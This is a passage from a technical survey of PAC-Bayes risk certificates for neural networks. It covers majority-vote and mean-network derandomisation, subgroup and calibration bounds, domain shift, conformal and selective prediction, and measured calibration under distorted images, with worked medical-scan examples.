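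They computed the bound for the Pythia models, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because the rounding failed. The bound improved with model size because the training loss, Σ and the loss added by rounding all fell. The two largest additions, C log V and √(2C), stayed the same because they depend only on the bits per weight and the number of tokens per weight.

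Finzi and colleagues expect these terms to shrink too. They estimated the information in each model from how its loss fell during training, and found that it grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of weights. At Pythia's sizes this method gives worse bounds than counting bits, but they predict that it will give better ones once models reach 20 to 30 billion weights.

The guarantee applies to the rounded model with some random guessing mixed in, and only to its predictions of one token at a time. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly limit errors in longer passages, and that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than its NLL on existing text.

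## From the randomised predictor to the classifier that is deployed

The certificates for a Gaussian Q apply to a randomised predictor, which draws new weights from Q for every prediction, whereas compression bounds apply to a network with fixed weights. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that one can also predict with the mean weights of Q, or average the outputs of many networks drawn from Q. The basic PAC-Bayes theorem does not cover either of these predictors, although users nearly always deploy one of them.

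Suppose 70% of the networks drawn from Q classify an eye scan as showing severe disease and 30% do not. If a doctor runs the scan through the randomised predictor twice, the two answers differ 42% of the time. The patient's referral would depend on chance, and anyone who disliked an answer could run the scan again. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where answers that vary at random would erode trust and violate medical protocols. An engineer could make the program reuse the same weights whenever it receives the same file, but it would still draw new weights for a second scan of the same eye.

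### Doubling the error rate

The oldest way to get a guarantee for a deterministic classifier is to use a majority vote, which gives the label that most networks drawn from Q choose. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, the vote is wrong only if at least half of the networks are wrong. If the randomised predictor has an error rate of 10%, then on average 10% of the networks are wrong about a scan. By Markov's inequality, at least half of the networks can be wrong on at most 20% of scans, so the vote's error rate is at most 20%. The same argument works with more than two labels, because a label with over half the votes always wins.

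The vote's error can reach twice that of the randomised predictor. If half of the networks misread each of 20% of the scans, and no network misreads the rest, the randomised predictor is wrong 10% of the time and the vote 20% (counting ties as errors). Usually, though, the vote does better than the randomised predictor, because when most networks read a scan correctly, they outvote the ones that don't. The factor-of-two bound doesn't account for this benefit, because it depends only on the networks' average error and is the same whether they make different mistakes or identical ones.

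### Counting the mistakes that networks share

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, take shared mistakes into account. Let J be the joint error, the probability that two networks drawn independently from Q both misread a new case. J is also the average of the squared share of wrong networks. When the share is at least ½, its square is at least ¼, so Markov's inequality gives

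error of the vote ≤ 4J

The C-bound, which Alexandre Lacasse and colleagues had derived earlier, also uses the randomised predictor's error rate G, which must be below one half:

error of the vote ≤ (J − G²) / (J − G + ¼)

If J and G are known exactly, the C-bound is never looser than the second-order bound, 4J. For example, suppose 5% of the scans are each misread by 60% of the networks, another 35% are each misread by 20% of the networks, and the rest are misread by none. G is then 10%, and J is 0.05 × 0.6² + 0.35 × 0.2², or 3.2%. The vote is wrong on 5% of the scans, while the second-order bound is 12.8% and the C-bound is 12.1%. The table compares this with three other cases in which G is also 10%.

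| How the networks err | Vote's true error | Factor of two | Second-order bound | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, each wrong on a different tenth of scans | 0% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| The mixed example above | 5% | 20% | 12.8% | 12.1% |
| Half the networks wrong on the same 20% of scans | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All networks wrong on the same 10% of scans | 10% | 20% | 40% | 36% |

The second-order bound is lower than the factor-of-two bound only when J is less than half of G, and it can be twice as high when the networks are nearly identical.

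In practice one has to estimate J from data. The PAC-Bayes theorem can bound it, but each estimate involves two networks, which doubles the KL term. This makes the second-order bound vacuous for the MNIST digit classifier with a training error of 9.5% and a KL divergence of 8,300 nats. Its joint training error is at least 0.095², or 0.9%, and even at that value the theorem only limits J to 27%, which exceeds 100% when multiplied by four. Doubling the classifier's certificate of 31.5% still gives a usable bound of 63%. The C-bound is even harder to estimate, because J and G also appear in its denominator, where small errors have a large effect.

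With two labels, J equals G minus half the rate at which two networks disagree. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so hospitals can use their many unlabelled scans. But Masegosa and colleagues expect this to help only when the number of unlabelled cases exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones. With 1,000 labelled scans, that means more than a million unlabelled ones.

The bounds were tested on random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, using 16 datasets and 100 trees per forest. When the trees had equal votes, the factor-of-two bound was the lowest on most datasets and the second-order bound was the lowest on five. The second-order bound was more useful for choosing how to weight the trees. Minimising the factor-of-two bound put nearly all the weight on a few of the best trees and raised the test error on every dataset. Minimising the second-order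 bound spread the weight more widely and usually did not raise the test error.

### Drawing one network and keeping it

Instead of combining networks, an engineer can draw a single network from Q and deploy it permanently. The average error of Q alone guarantees little about that network, which might be one of the worst. "Disintegrated" PAC-Bayes bounds cover it directly. In a version by Omar Rivasplata and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the data and the draw of w,

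n × kl(training error of w || true error of w) ≤ log( Q(w)/P(w) ) + log(2√n/δ)

The proof is close to that of the ordinary theorem. Weighting each draw of w from Q by P(w)/Q(w) gives the same average as drawing w from P, so the moment bound still applies. Markov's inequality then gives a bound that holds with high probability over both the data and the draw of w.

The average of log(Q(w)/P(w)) over Q is KL(Q||P), so a typical network drawn from Q gets about the same bound as the randomised predictor. But the guarantee covers only a single draw, so an engineer who draws 20 networks and keeps the best has to divide δ by 20. The engineer must also fix in advance the procedure that turns data into Q, which the ordinary PAC-Bayesian theorem does not require.

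Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, found that the logarithm of Q(w)/P(w) varies so much between draws that it is hard to minimise in training. They replaced it with a Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and does not depend on the draw. For two Gaussians of equal width, the divergence they use is twice the KL. Their bound also adds about 8 nats when δ is 0.05. In one MNIST setting, training on their bound gave a limit of 1.1%, while training on the version with the logarithm gave 25.4%. At a lower learning rate, the two limits were often almost equal.

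At that lower rate, one setting gave a bound of 1.3% and a test error of 0.8% on MNIST, and a bound of 10.7% and a test error of 10.4% on FashionMNIST. Viallard and colleagues report higher corresponding bounds for the randomised predictor, 3.6% and 15.6%. These bounds are higher mainly because they estimated the predictor's training error from only 400 sampled networks, which adds a large allowance for sampling error. With the 150,000 networks that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used, the randomised predictor would have had the slightly lower bound of the two.

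These low figures also depend on priors learned from half of the data. In the setting above, the divergence between Q and P was at most 0.001 nats, so testing the prior's network on held-out data would have given a limit at least as low. When Q is far from P, doubling the divergence raises the limit much more. For the digit classifier, the limit would rise from 31.5% to about 43% if Q and P had equal widths.

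### The mean network

Most engineers would rather deploy the mean weights than a random draw from Q. The certificate for the random draw does not automatically hold for the mean network, because a neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. For example, averaging the weights of two good networks whose hidden units are in a different order can produce a bad network. If the loss were convex, the mean network's loss could never exceed the average loss of networks drawn from Q, and the certificate would hold for it too.

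*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) bounds how much the difference between the mean network's loss and the randomised predictor's can change from the training data to new cases. The difference can be measured on the training data, but its change on new cases is unknown. The bound uses the slope and curvature of the network's outputs as the weights vary. Earlier work relied instead on margins, the gap between the score of the correct label and the next highest score. If the margin is large and noise in the weights changes the scores only a little, the noisy networks and the mean network choose the same label.

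Neither bound was useful in the MNIST experiments by Lemire Paquin and colleagues. For networks with one hidden layer, their bound and an earlier margin bound by Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj were both 100%. To compare the two, they calculated both bounds as if there were billions of training images. With 100 billion images and the lower of two learning rates, doubling the width of the hidden layer raised their bound by about 21% and the margin bound by 69%, while the actual test error fell slightly. These figures are still optimistic, because some of the quantities in the new bound were estimates rather than proven limits.

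### An exact relation, and what it costs to use

Leblanc and Germain start from an equation that holds for any fixed classifier, including a mean network or a vote. Let b be the average share of networks drawn from Q that are wrong on the cases the classifier gets wrong, and a the average share that are wrong on the cases it gets right. If a and b differ, then

error of the classifier = (G − a) / (b − a)

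If G is 10%, a is 5% and b is 70%, the classifier's error rate is 7.7%, lower than the randomised predictor's.

In practice, a and b are unknown. PAC-Bayes can bound them from data, but only for a classifier chosen before seeing those data, and counting such a classifier's mistakes is simpler. An accurate classifier also makes few mistakes, which leaves little data for estimating b. For majority votes, Leblanc and Germain therefore use limits on a and b that hold for any data. A wrong vote means that b is at least ½, and a cannot be negative, so the equation again gives the factor of two.

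The partition bound improves on the factor of 2 by considering how the voting weight can divide. With three equal voters, the vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, so b, the share of the weight on wrong voters, is at least ⅔ and the factor falls from 2 to 1.5. With five equal voters the factor is 1.67, and with 51 it is 1.96. In general, the lower limit on b is the weight of the larger group when the weights are split into two groups as evenly as possible.

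The bound requires a finite list of voters and works only for certain forms of Q. The simplest form draws one voter at a time, while the Dirichlet form draws a complete set of voting weights. Q can also be Gaussian, but the partition bound then works only with two labels. Leblanc and Germain tested the method on seven two-class datasets with simple threshold rules as voters, and on five multi-class datasets with forests of 200 trees. The partition bound was the lowest on all twelve. The table shows four of these datasets, the first two of which have two classes.

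| Dataset | Factor of two: bound | Test error | Second-order: bound | Test error | Partition: bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 46.9% | 22.2% | 52.9% | 15.8% | 23.2% | 21.7% |
| Mush | 12.2% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| MNIST | 26.9% | 8.0% | 44.7% | 4.4% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Sensor | 16.8% | 4.1% | 21.2% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

On Sensor, the partition method gave both the best bound and the best classifier. On MNIST, it lowered the bound by about 3 percentage points compared with using the factor of two, but nearly tripled the test error. This is probably because the method removes small weights and enlarges big ones to make an even split impossible, which leaves too few trees for their mistakes to cancel out. With a Dirichlet distribution, the MNIST test error was only 4.3%, but the bound was 31.3%.

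Leblanc and Germain leave neural networks to future work. A Gaussian over a network's weights describes infinitely many voters. Their votes can usually split almost exactly in half, so the factor would return to 2.

### A certificate for averaged probabilities

Model averaging averages the networks' softmax probabilities instead of counting their votes, and the two methods can disagree. If three networks give severe disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the majority vote is against severe disease, but the average probability of severe disease is 0.57.

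The factor of two still holds when the label is chosen by averaging the networks' probabilities, provided each network's loss is the probability it gives to wrong labels rather than a count of its errors. When the average favours a wrong label, the correct label has a probability of at most half, so the average loss is at least half. The PAC-Bayes theorem applies to this loss because it lies between 0 and 1, and twice the resulting bound is therefore an upper bound on the averaged classifier's error rate. The second-order bound and the C-bound carry over in the same way, but the bounds for a single draw and for the mean network do not, because they concern different classifiers.

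A bound on the networks' mean NLL also holds for the NLL of their averaged probabilities, which is never higher. This remains true if one caps the loss by mixing some random guessing into the predictions, but it can fail if one replaces very small probabilities with a minimum. Bounds on the NLL are often too loose to be useful, however.

If the probability given to wrong labels is close to the error rate, doubling raises the best MNIST certificate of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues from 1.55% to about 3.1%, and their best CIFAR-10 certificate from 16.7% to about 33%. A hospital that saves 50 networks drawn from Q and always averages their predictions has a fixed classifier, which it can test on held-out cases. With an error rate of 1.04% on 10,000 such cases, the held-out bound would be about 1.3%. Doubling a certificate makes sense mainly when the hospital cannot set aside enough labelled cases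 for that test.

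## What an error certificate leaves open: calibration, subgroups, shifted data and single cases

A risk certificate limits only the average error rate over cases from a single source. A classifier can satisfy its certificate and still fail for a whole group of patients, produce misleading probabilities or perform poorly in a new clinic.

### Rare diseases and small groups

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. A program that calls everyone healthy misses every case, but its error rate is only 1%. Its KL divergence is zero because it was not trained, so with 10,000 labelled patients, 100 of them ill, the PAC-Bayes theorem gives a valid certificate, at 95% confidence, that its error rate is at most 1.5%.

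A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of patients, an overall error rate of 2% allows an error rate of 40% in that group, provided the classifier makes no other mistakes. In general, the limit for a group is the certificate divided by the group's share of cases. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network could misread every picture of a cat and still satisfy the 16.7% certificate of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

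The simplest remedy is to apply the theorem to each class or group separately, since the patients with the disease are also an independent sample from one source. Suppose the randomised predictor misses 5% of the 100 patients who are ill, and KL(Q||P) is 10 nats. The theorem then gives an upper bound of about 26% on the true miss rate. With 10,000 ill patients the bound would be 6.4%, but at a prevalence of 1%, finding that many would require labelling a million people.

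One can also weight the loss so that errors on the rare class count more. If each class contributes half of the loss, the program that calls everyone healthy has a loss of 50% instead of 1%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) uses such a weighting because a robot's failures are rare but important. The weights depend on how common each class is, which the engineer has to estimate from the same sample. The ordinary theorem does not cover weights estimated this way, so the paper adds a term to its bound.

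*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss under the worst-case weighting of the groups, where no group may count for more than 1/α times its normal share. At α = 1, the weighted loss is the ordinary average. For a disease with a prevalence of 1%, all the weight can fall on the ill patients when α = 0.01. The bound's penalty is then about twice what it would be for the ill patients alone, because it adds the penalties of both groups.

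Atbir and colleagues trained small networks on four unbalanced datasets, including a mammography dataset in which 2% of cases belong to the rarer class. Grouping cases by class gave the best F-score, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of flags that are correct. However, the α with the lowest bound did not give the best F-score, so an engineer cannot use the bound to choose α. Q was trained with a learning rate of only 10⁻⁸ for ten passes through the data, so it probably hardly moved from the learned prior. A held-out test of each class might therefore have given similar guarantees.

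### Bounding every kind of mistake

With more than two classes, it also matters which label the classifier gives by mistake. A confusion matrix records how often cases of each class receive each label. Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification*, bounded the difference between the observed and true matrices, leaving out the correct answers. They measure the size of a matrix by its operator norm, the most by which it can lengthen a vector. With Q̄ classes and m cases in the rarest one, the norm of the difference is at most

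√( 8Q̄/(m − 8Q̄) × ( KL(Q||P) + log(m/(4δ)) ) )

For the five grades of retinopathy, the norm of an error matrix cannot exceed 2. With 100 cases of the rarest grade and 95% confidence, the formula gives a bound of 2.03 even if the KL divergence is zero, so the bound is vacuous. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 50,000 cases of that grade.

*Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound* (Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj, 2024) gives a more practical bound. The user sorts all outcomes into M types, such as missed disease, false alarm and correct answer. The theorem then limits the KL divergence between the observed and true shares of these types, much as the ordinary theorem does for right and wrong answers. If a clinic decides after training that a missed case is 50 times as serious as a false alarm, rather than 10 times, it can calculate a new limit on the total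 harm without retraining the network, and the new limit holds with the same confidence.

Bounding several error types together makes the logarithmic term larger, roughly in proportion to the number of types, M. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the term is 7.8 nats for two types, 12.2 for three and 88 for the 25 combinations of true and predicted retinopathy grade. The bound also limits each type of error as a share of all patients. In the example above, the 5 missed cases are 0.05% of the 10,000 patients, and the three-type bound limits the true share to 0.37%. If 1% of patients are ill, up to 37% of them could be missed under this limit, compared with 26% under the separate bound.

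### A bound on calibration error

Fujisawa and Futami (2024) asked in *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* whether a network with a low ECE on its training data will also have a low ECE on new data. This is harder to prove than the corresponding result for the error rate. Each patient adds 0 or 1 to the count of errors, regardless of the other patients. The ECE compares averages within bins, so the effect of one wrong answer depends on the other answers in its bin. Among five predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, one wrong answer is consistent with calibration, but a second suggests overconfidence.

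The ECE is also inexact on any finite set of cases. If a perfectly calibrated network makes predictions for 100 patients with a confidence of 0.8, it will typically get about 77 or 83 of them right, so chance produces a gap of around 0.03 in that bin.

The usual proof for the binary kl needs a loss that is a sum of independent terms, so Fujisawa and Futami instead bounded how much a single case can change the ECE. Their Theorem 2 compares the ECE on n training cases with the average ECE on n new ones. With B bins, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two, averaged over networks drawn from Q, is at most

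( KL(Q||P) + B log 2 + log(1/δ) + 4λ²/n ) / λ

The term B log 2 allows for every combination of overconfident and underconfident bins. As in the linear PAC-Bayes bound, the engineer chooses λ in advance. The best choice makes the bound equal to

4 × √( ( KL(Q||P) + B log 2 + log(1/δ) ) / n )

The following figures are calculated from this formula and are not Fujisawa and Futami's own. With 15 bins, 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the allowed gap is about 0.15 even if the KL divergence is zero, nearly as large as the ECE of 0.165 that Guo and colleagues found for a badly overconfident network. With a KL divergence of 100 nats, the gap is about 0.43. For the MNIST digit classifier, with a KL divergence of 8,300 nats and 60,000 images, it is 1.49, which is vacuous because the ECE cannot exceed 1. Even with a KL divergence of zero, reducing the gap to 0.02 would take over 500,000 cases, while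 10,000 are enough for the same gap in the error rate.

The bound also covers the average ECE of single networks drawn from Q, not the ECE of their averaged predictions. The two can be very different, since averaging made IVON well calibrated on CIFAR-100.

A second theorem compares the ECE on the training data with the true calibration error, which is defined without bins. Wide bins hide errors that cancel out, while narrow bins contain too few cases to measure the error reliably. The best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of cases, n, so it is about 10 for 1,000 cases and 100 for a million. With that choice, the remaining error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many cases. The theorem assumes that the true frequency of correct answers changes smoothly with the stated confidence. Fujisawa and Futami argue that no method can achieve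 a faster rate without stronger assumptions.

All of this concerns only the probability of the predicted label. A doctor may also want to know whether the other probabilities are right, for instance when a photograph gets 60% for mild disease and 30% for severe. If all K class probabilities are binned together, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(K+2)), where n is the number of cases, so with five grades, halving the error takes about 128 times as many cases.

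### Recalibration with a KL penalty

The KL divergence is usually much smaller if one keeps the network fixed and learns only a correction to its probabilities, using separate data. Fujisawa and Futami learn a distribution over such corrections in their method, PAC-Bayes recalibration. They minimise a classification loss plus the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, with a KL penalty whose strength they tune. The Brier score is easier to minimise than the ECE, and its square root is an upper bound on the ECE.

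They compared the method with temperature scaling and with an earlier method that also uses a Gaussian process as the correction, but omits the Brier score and keeps the KL penalty fixed. The table shows the ECE of four networks on CIFAR-100. Accuracy hardly changed.

| Network | No recalibration | Gaussian process | PAC-Bayes recalibration | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.022 |
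| Wide ResNet | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| ResNeXt | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| DenseNet | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.022 |

PAC-Bayes recalibration improved on the Gaussian process for three of the four networks, but temperature scaling, which learns a single number, was far better for AlexNet and DenseNet. Jonathan Wenger and colleagues had reported that the Gaussian process outperforms temperature scaling. Fujisawa and Futami suspect that this was partly because Wenger's group measured the ECE with 100 bins, which would require about a million test cases.

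In another experiment, corrections with a larger KL divergence tended to have a larger gap between ECE on the recalibration data and ECE on new data. The theory predicts this, but the relation was noisy. With that experiment's 1,000 recalibration cases and ten bins, the formula allows a gap of 0.40 even when the KL divergence is zero. So the theory supports penalising complicated corrections, but using it to certify that a particular network is well calibrated would require far more data.

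### When the new cases come from a different source

If a hospital buys a different camera, these bounds no longer apply. Haußmann and colleagues class such a shift as a systematic uncertainty because more data from the original source does not reduce it.

Domain-adaptation bounds are meant to extend a guarantee to a new source that has inputs but no labels. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) points out that earlier bounds of this kind add the same three terms: the error on the old source, a distance between the old and new inputs, and a term that nobody can estimate without labels from the new source.

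Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, derived a version for two labels. Since the randomised predictor's error rate is the joint error J plus half the rate of disagreement,

error on new source ≤ error on old source + ½ × |change in disagreement| + |change in J|

Suppose that in the old clinic the error rate is 10%, the networks disagree 12% of the time, and J is 4%. In the new clinic they disagree on 16% of the photographs, which the engineer can measure without labels. The extra disagreement adds 2 percentage points to the error rate, so if J is still 4%, the error rate is 12%. But if the new camera produces a reflection that nearly all the networks mistake for disease, J might be 30%, and the error rate would be 38%, while the measured disagreement would still be 16%. Germain, Habrard and colleagues say that in practice they assume the change in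 J is small and neglect it.

Their second bound multiplies the old joint error by a factor that measures how much more common some cases are in the new source, and adds a term for cases that never occur in the old source. Both the factor and the term depend on the true labels as well as the images, so unlabelled photographs are not enough to measure them unless one assumes that the same image would have the same label in both clinics.

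*PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to more than two classes. Its unmeasurable term is the lowest total error that any one network could achieve on the old and new samples together. Researchers can calculate a limit on this term in experiments where they have the new labels, but a clinic without those labels cannot. The distance between the two sets of inputs is also difficult to measure, because it requires finding the network whose disagreements differ most between the old and new images. An ordinary training run may miss that network and so underestimate the distance. Sicilia and colleagues remark that most assumptions in this field are untestable in practice.

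A small labelled sample from the new clinic avoids these problems. If the classifier makes 4 mistakes on 100 photographs taken there, the Chernoff test set bound limits its error rate to about 11% with 95% confidence, without any assumption about how similar the two clinics are.

### Why no method can guarantee every single case

A patient would like a guarantee for their own photograph, but *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) cites earlier proofs that no method can return non-trivial sets of possible diagnoses that include the right one at least 90% of the time for every photograph, whatever the source of the data.

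The reason is that almost no photograph occurs twice. Suppose photographs nearly identical to this patient's make up one millionth of the source. Then 99% of samples of 10,000 patients will contain none of them. Suppose also that there are two possible sources, which differ only in that everyone with such a photograph is healthy in the first and ill in the second. Samples without such a photograph look the same under both, so the method cannot use them to distinguish the sources. To include the right answer 90% of the time under either source, it has to return "healthy or ill" for this photograph at least 79% of the time. The same argument applies to every other photograph, including those that look clear. A program that ignored the images could do about as well by including each diagnosis at random 90% of the time.

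The argument fails if inputs often repeat. With only 20 possible combinations of symptoms, a researcher could count outcomes for each one. It also fails if we make assumptions about the source, for example that similar photographs have similar diagnoses. A Bayesian neural network gives a probability for each case, but that probability is only as good as the network's prior, likelihood and approximation to the posterior.

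### What conformal prediction guarantees instead

Conformal prediction returns sets of labels that contain the right one with a chosen probability, on average over patients. It works with any classifier:

1. Set aside N labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the classifier did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
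3. For 90% coverage, sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (N + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 cases, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.75, the set contains every grade with a probability of at least 0.25. A photograph with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 gets a set of two grades. The guarantee holds because the new patient's score, when ranked with the 99 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it is among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90%. If the classifier's probabilities are badly wrong, the sets will be large but will still have the right coverage.

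The 90% is an average, so it has the same weakness as a risk certificate. If coverage is 50% for a group that makes up 5% of patients and 92.1% for the rest, it is still 90% overall. Some methods guarantee coverage within groups defined in advance, but they again need enough cases from each group. Kiyani and colleagues learn the groups from the data by looking for sets of patients that differ in how uncertain their predictions are.

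The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* contrasts this with PAC-Bayes guarantees, which hold with high probability for the engineer's particular dataset. In its experiments, many individual conformal predictors missed the promised safety level, although their average met it. An engineer can fix this by setting a higher target. With 1,000 calibration cases, a standard formula gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points, so a target of 93.9% ensures at least 90% with 95% confidence.

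### Combining conformal prediction with PAC-Bayes

Conformal sets can be too large to be useful. Adjusting the classifier on the calibration cases can shrink them, but this breaks the guarantee because the scores of those cases are then lower than those of new patients. The usual solution is to adjust the classifier on half of the cases and set the threshold on the other half. Sharma, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *PAC-Bayes Generalization Certificates for Learned Inductive Conformal Prediction*, use a PAC-Bayes bound to do both on the same cases.

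Sharma and colleagues learn a distribution Q over the adjustable weights and set the threshold for a stricter coverage than they need. The gap between the two coverage levels determines a KL budget, which limits how far Q can move from the prior, and the guarantee holds for every Q within that budget. With 5,000 cases, a target of 90% and a threshold set for 93%, the budget is about 20 nats at 95% confidence. This is far below the digit classifier's 8,300 nats, so they normally learn the prior from part of the calibration data.

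In one experiment, they took a network trained on clean MNIST digits and adapted it to noisy, rotated ones. With 1,000 calibration cases, the usual split method overfitted, and its sets were even larger than those of the unadjusted network. The PAC-Bayes method avoided this. When the split method used a simple formula for its threshold, the PAC-Bayes sets were about the same size or smaller, but they were larger when the split method used a more exact formula. As with error rates, a good held-out bound was hard to improve on. The guarantee again applies to a randomised predictor, and each draw from Q needs its own threshold. The calibration digits had the same noise and rotation as the test digits, so the experiment does not show that conformal prediction can handle an unexpected shift.

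More recent work tries to adapt the guarantee to the individual input. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) filters a language model's answers with a threshold that depends on the prompt. It lowers the permitted failure rate by a safety margin to certify the learned rule itself, not just the average over calibration sets. If the permitted rate is 10% and the margin is 12 percentage points, the target rate becomes zero. The certificate also assumes that the scores for any given prompt have a smooth distribution.

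### Guarantees for selective prediction

A clinic that refers doubtful cases to a doctor can get a guarantee for the cases its classifier answers. In the earlier example, the classifier answered 8,000 of 10,000 cases and got 400 of them wrong. If none of these cases was used in training, and the clinic chose its threshold from a list of 100 fixed beforehand, the Chernoff bound limits the error rate on answered cases to 6.0% with 95% confidence.

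Conformal risk control, which *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) restates, extends conformal prediction to other losses, provided they never rise as the rule becomes more cautious. The rate of wrong answers that no doctor reviews meets this condition, because referring more cases to a doctor can only reduce it. Suppose a clinic has 999 labelled cases and wants at most 2% of all patients to receive an unreviewed wrong answer. It should refer just enough cases to leave no more than 19 such errors among the 999. The 2% limit holds on average over calibration sets and is a share of all patients, so if the classifier answers only half of the cases, up to 4% of its answers may be wrong.

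## Measured calibration on benchmarks and under shifted data

Bounds computed on one source of data do not carry over to another, so researchers test trained networks on deliberately altered images. In an influential comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur and noise, each at five intensities. This is a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the correct labels do not. Ideally, a network's confidence would fall as fast as its accuracy.

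### Calibration on distorted photographs

The table gives the median result over all the distorted test sets. The last-layer methods apply variational inference or dropout only right before the output, so they need little more computation than an ordinary network. The full variational and dropout networks averaged 128 draws for each image.

| Method | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet NLL | ImageNet ECE |
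|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.12 | 0.127 | 2.91 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.87 | 0.049 | 2.84 | 0.072 |
| Variational inference | 0.82 | 0.064 | not run | not run |
| Variational, last layer only | 1.16 | 0.135 | 3.50 | 0.106 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.77 | 0.034 | 3.05 | 0.043 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 1.09 | 0.136 | 2.86 | 0.071 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.65 | 0.037 | 2.45 | 0.032 |

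Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortions grew stronger, but ensembles degraded least. On each method's worst quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, ECE was at least 0.288 for the plain network, 0.180 for temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling uses a single T chosen on undistorted images, which is too low once the network makes many more mistakes.

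Ovadia and colleagues conclude that methods that account for epistemic uncertainty clearly beat temperature scaling under strong shift. This is true of ensembles, but their figures for variational inference are less convincing. On CIFAR-10, variational inference had a better median NLL than temperature scaling but a worse median ECE. Its ECE was 0.187 or more on a quarter of the test sets, which was no better than with temperature scaling. The network was also only partly variational. To make training work, they replaced one layer in each residual branch with a variational one, removed batch normalisation and tuned the starting values carefully.

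Variational inference was hard to get working on ImageNet, and it failed at predicting clicks on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements. The variational network's negative log-likelihood there was 7.48, compared with 0.79 for the plain network. On the same data, temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error under shift from 0.097 to 0.113.

On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but gave the best probabilities on strongly rotated or shifted ones. The methods ranked differently on the other datasets, so success on MNIST, where researchers test many variational methods, is weak evidence about harder tasks.

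The study also tested networks on inputs that belong to none of their training classes. Most of the networks trained on digits gave confident answers when shown images of letters, and the variational network was the least confident. For CIFAR-10 networks shown house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy, but this has limited use because a T above 1 raises the entropy of familiar images too. In the hardest test, networks trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria were also given DNA from 60 others. Even for ensembles, the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

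An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ensembling. To check whether size explained this benefit, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, but this improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong shift. The last-layer methods, which add little computation, mostly did no better than the plain network. The clearest gains over temperature scaling therefore came from methods that need as much computation per prediction as several full networks.

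### Why near-exact posteriors can fail on noisy images

Averaging over the exact posterior can make predictions less accurate than a single network's when the data shift. In the study that ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 512 processors, HMC classified 44% of the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 69% for a plain network, although HMC was more than five percentage points more accurate on clean images. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why HMC did worse on the corrupted images.

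HMC was tested on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 against ensembles of ten networks and a single network trained by SGD to a peak of the posterior, which amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. HMC was competitive on clean images but did worse than the single network on many of the distortions. With one of the priors, a convolutional network's accuracy under HMC fell to the level of random guessing on foggy or brightened digits, while the ensemble's stayed above 90%.

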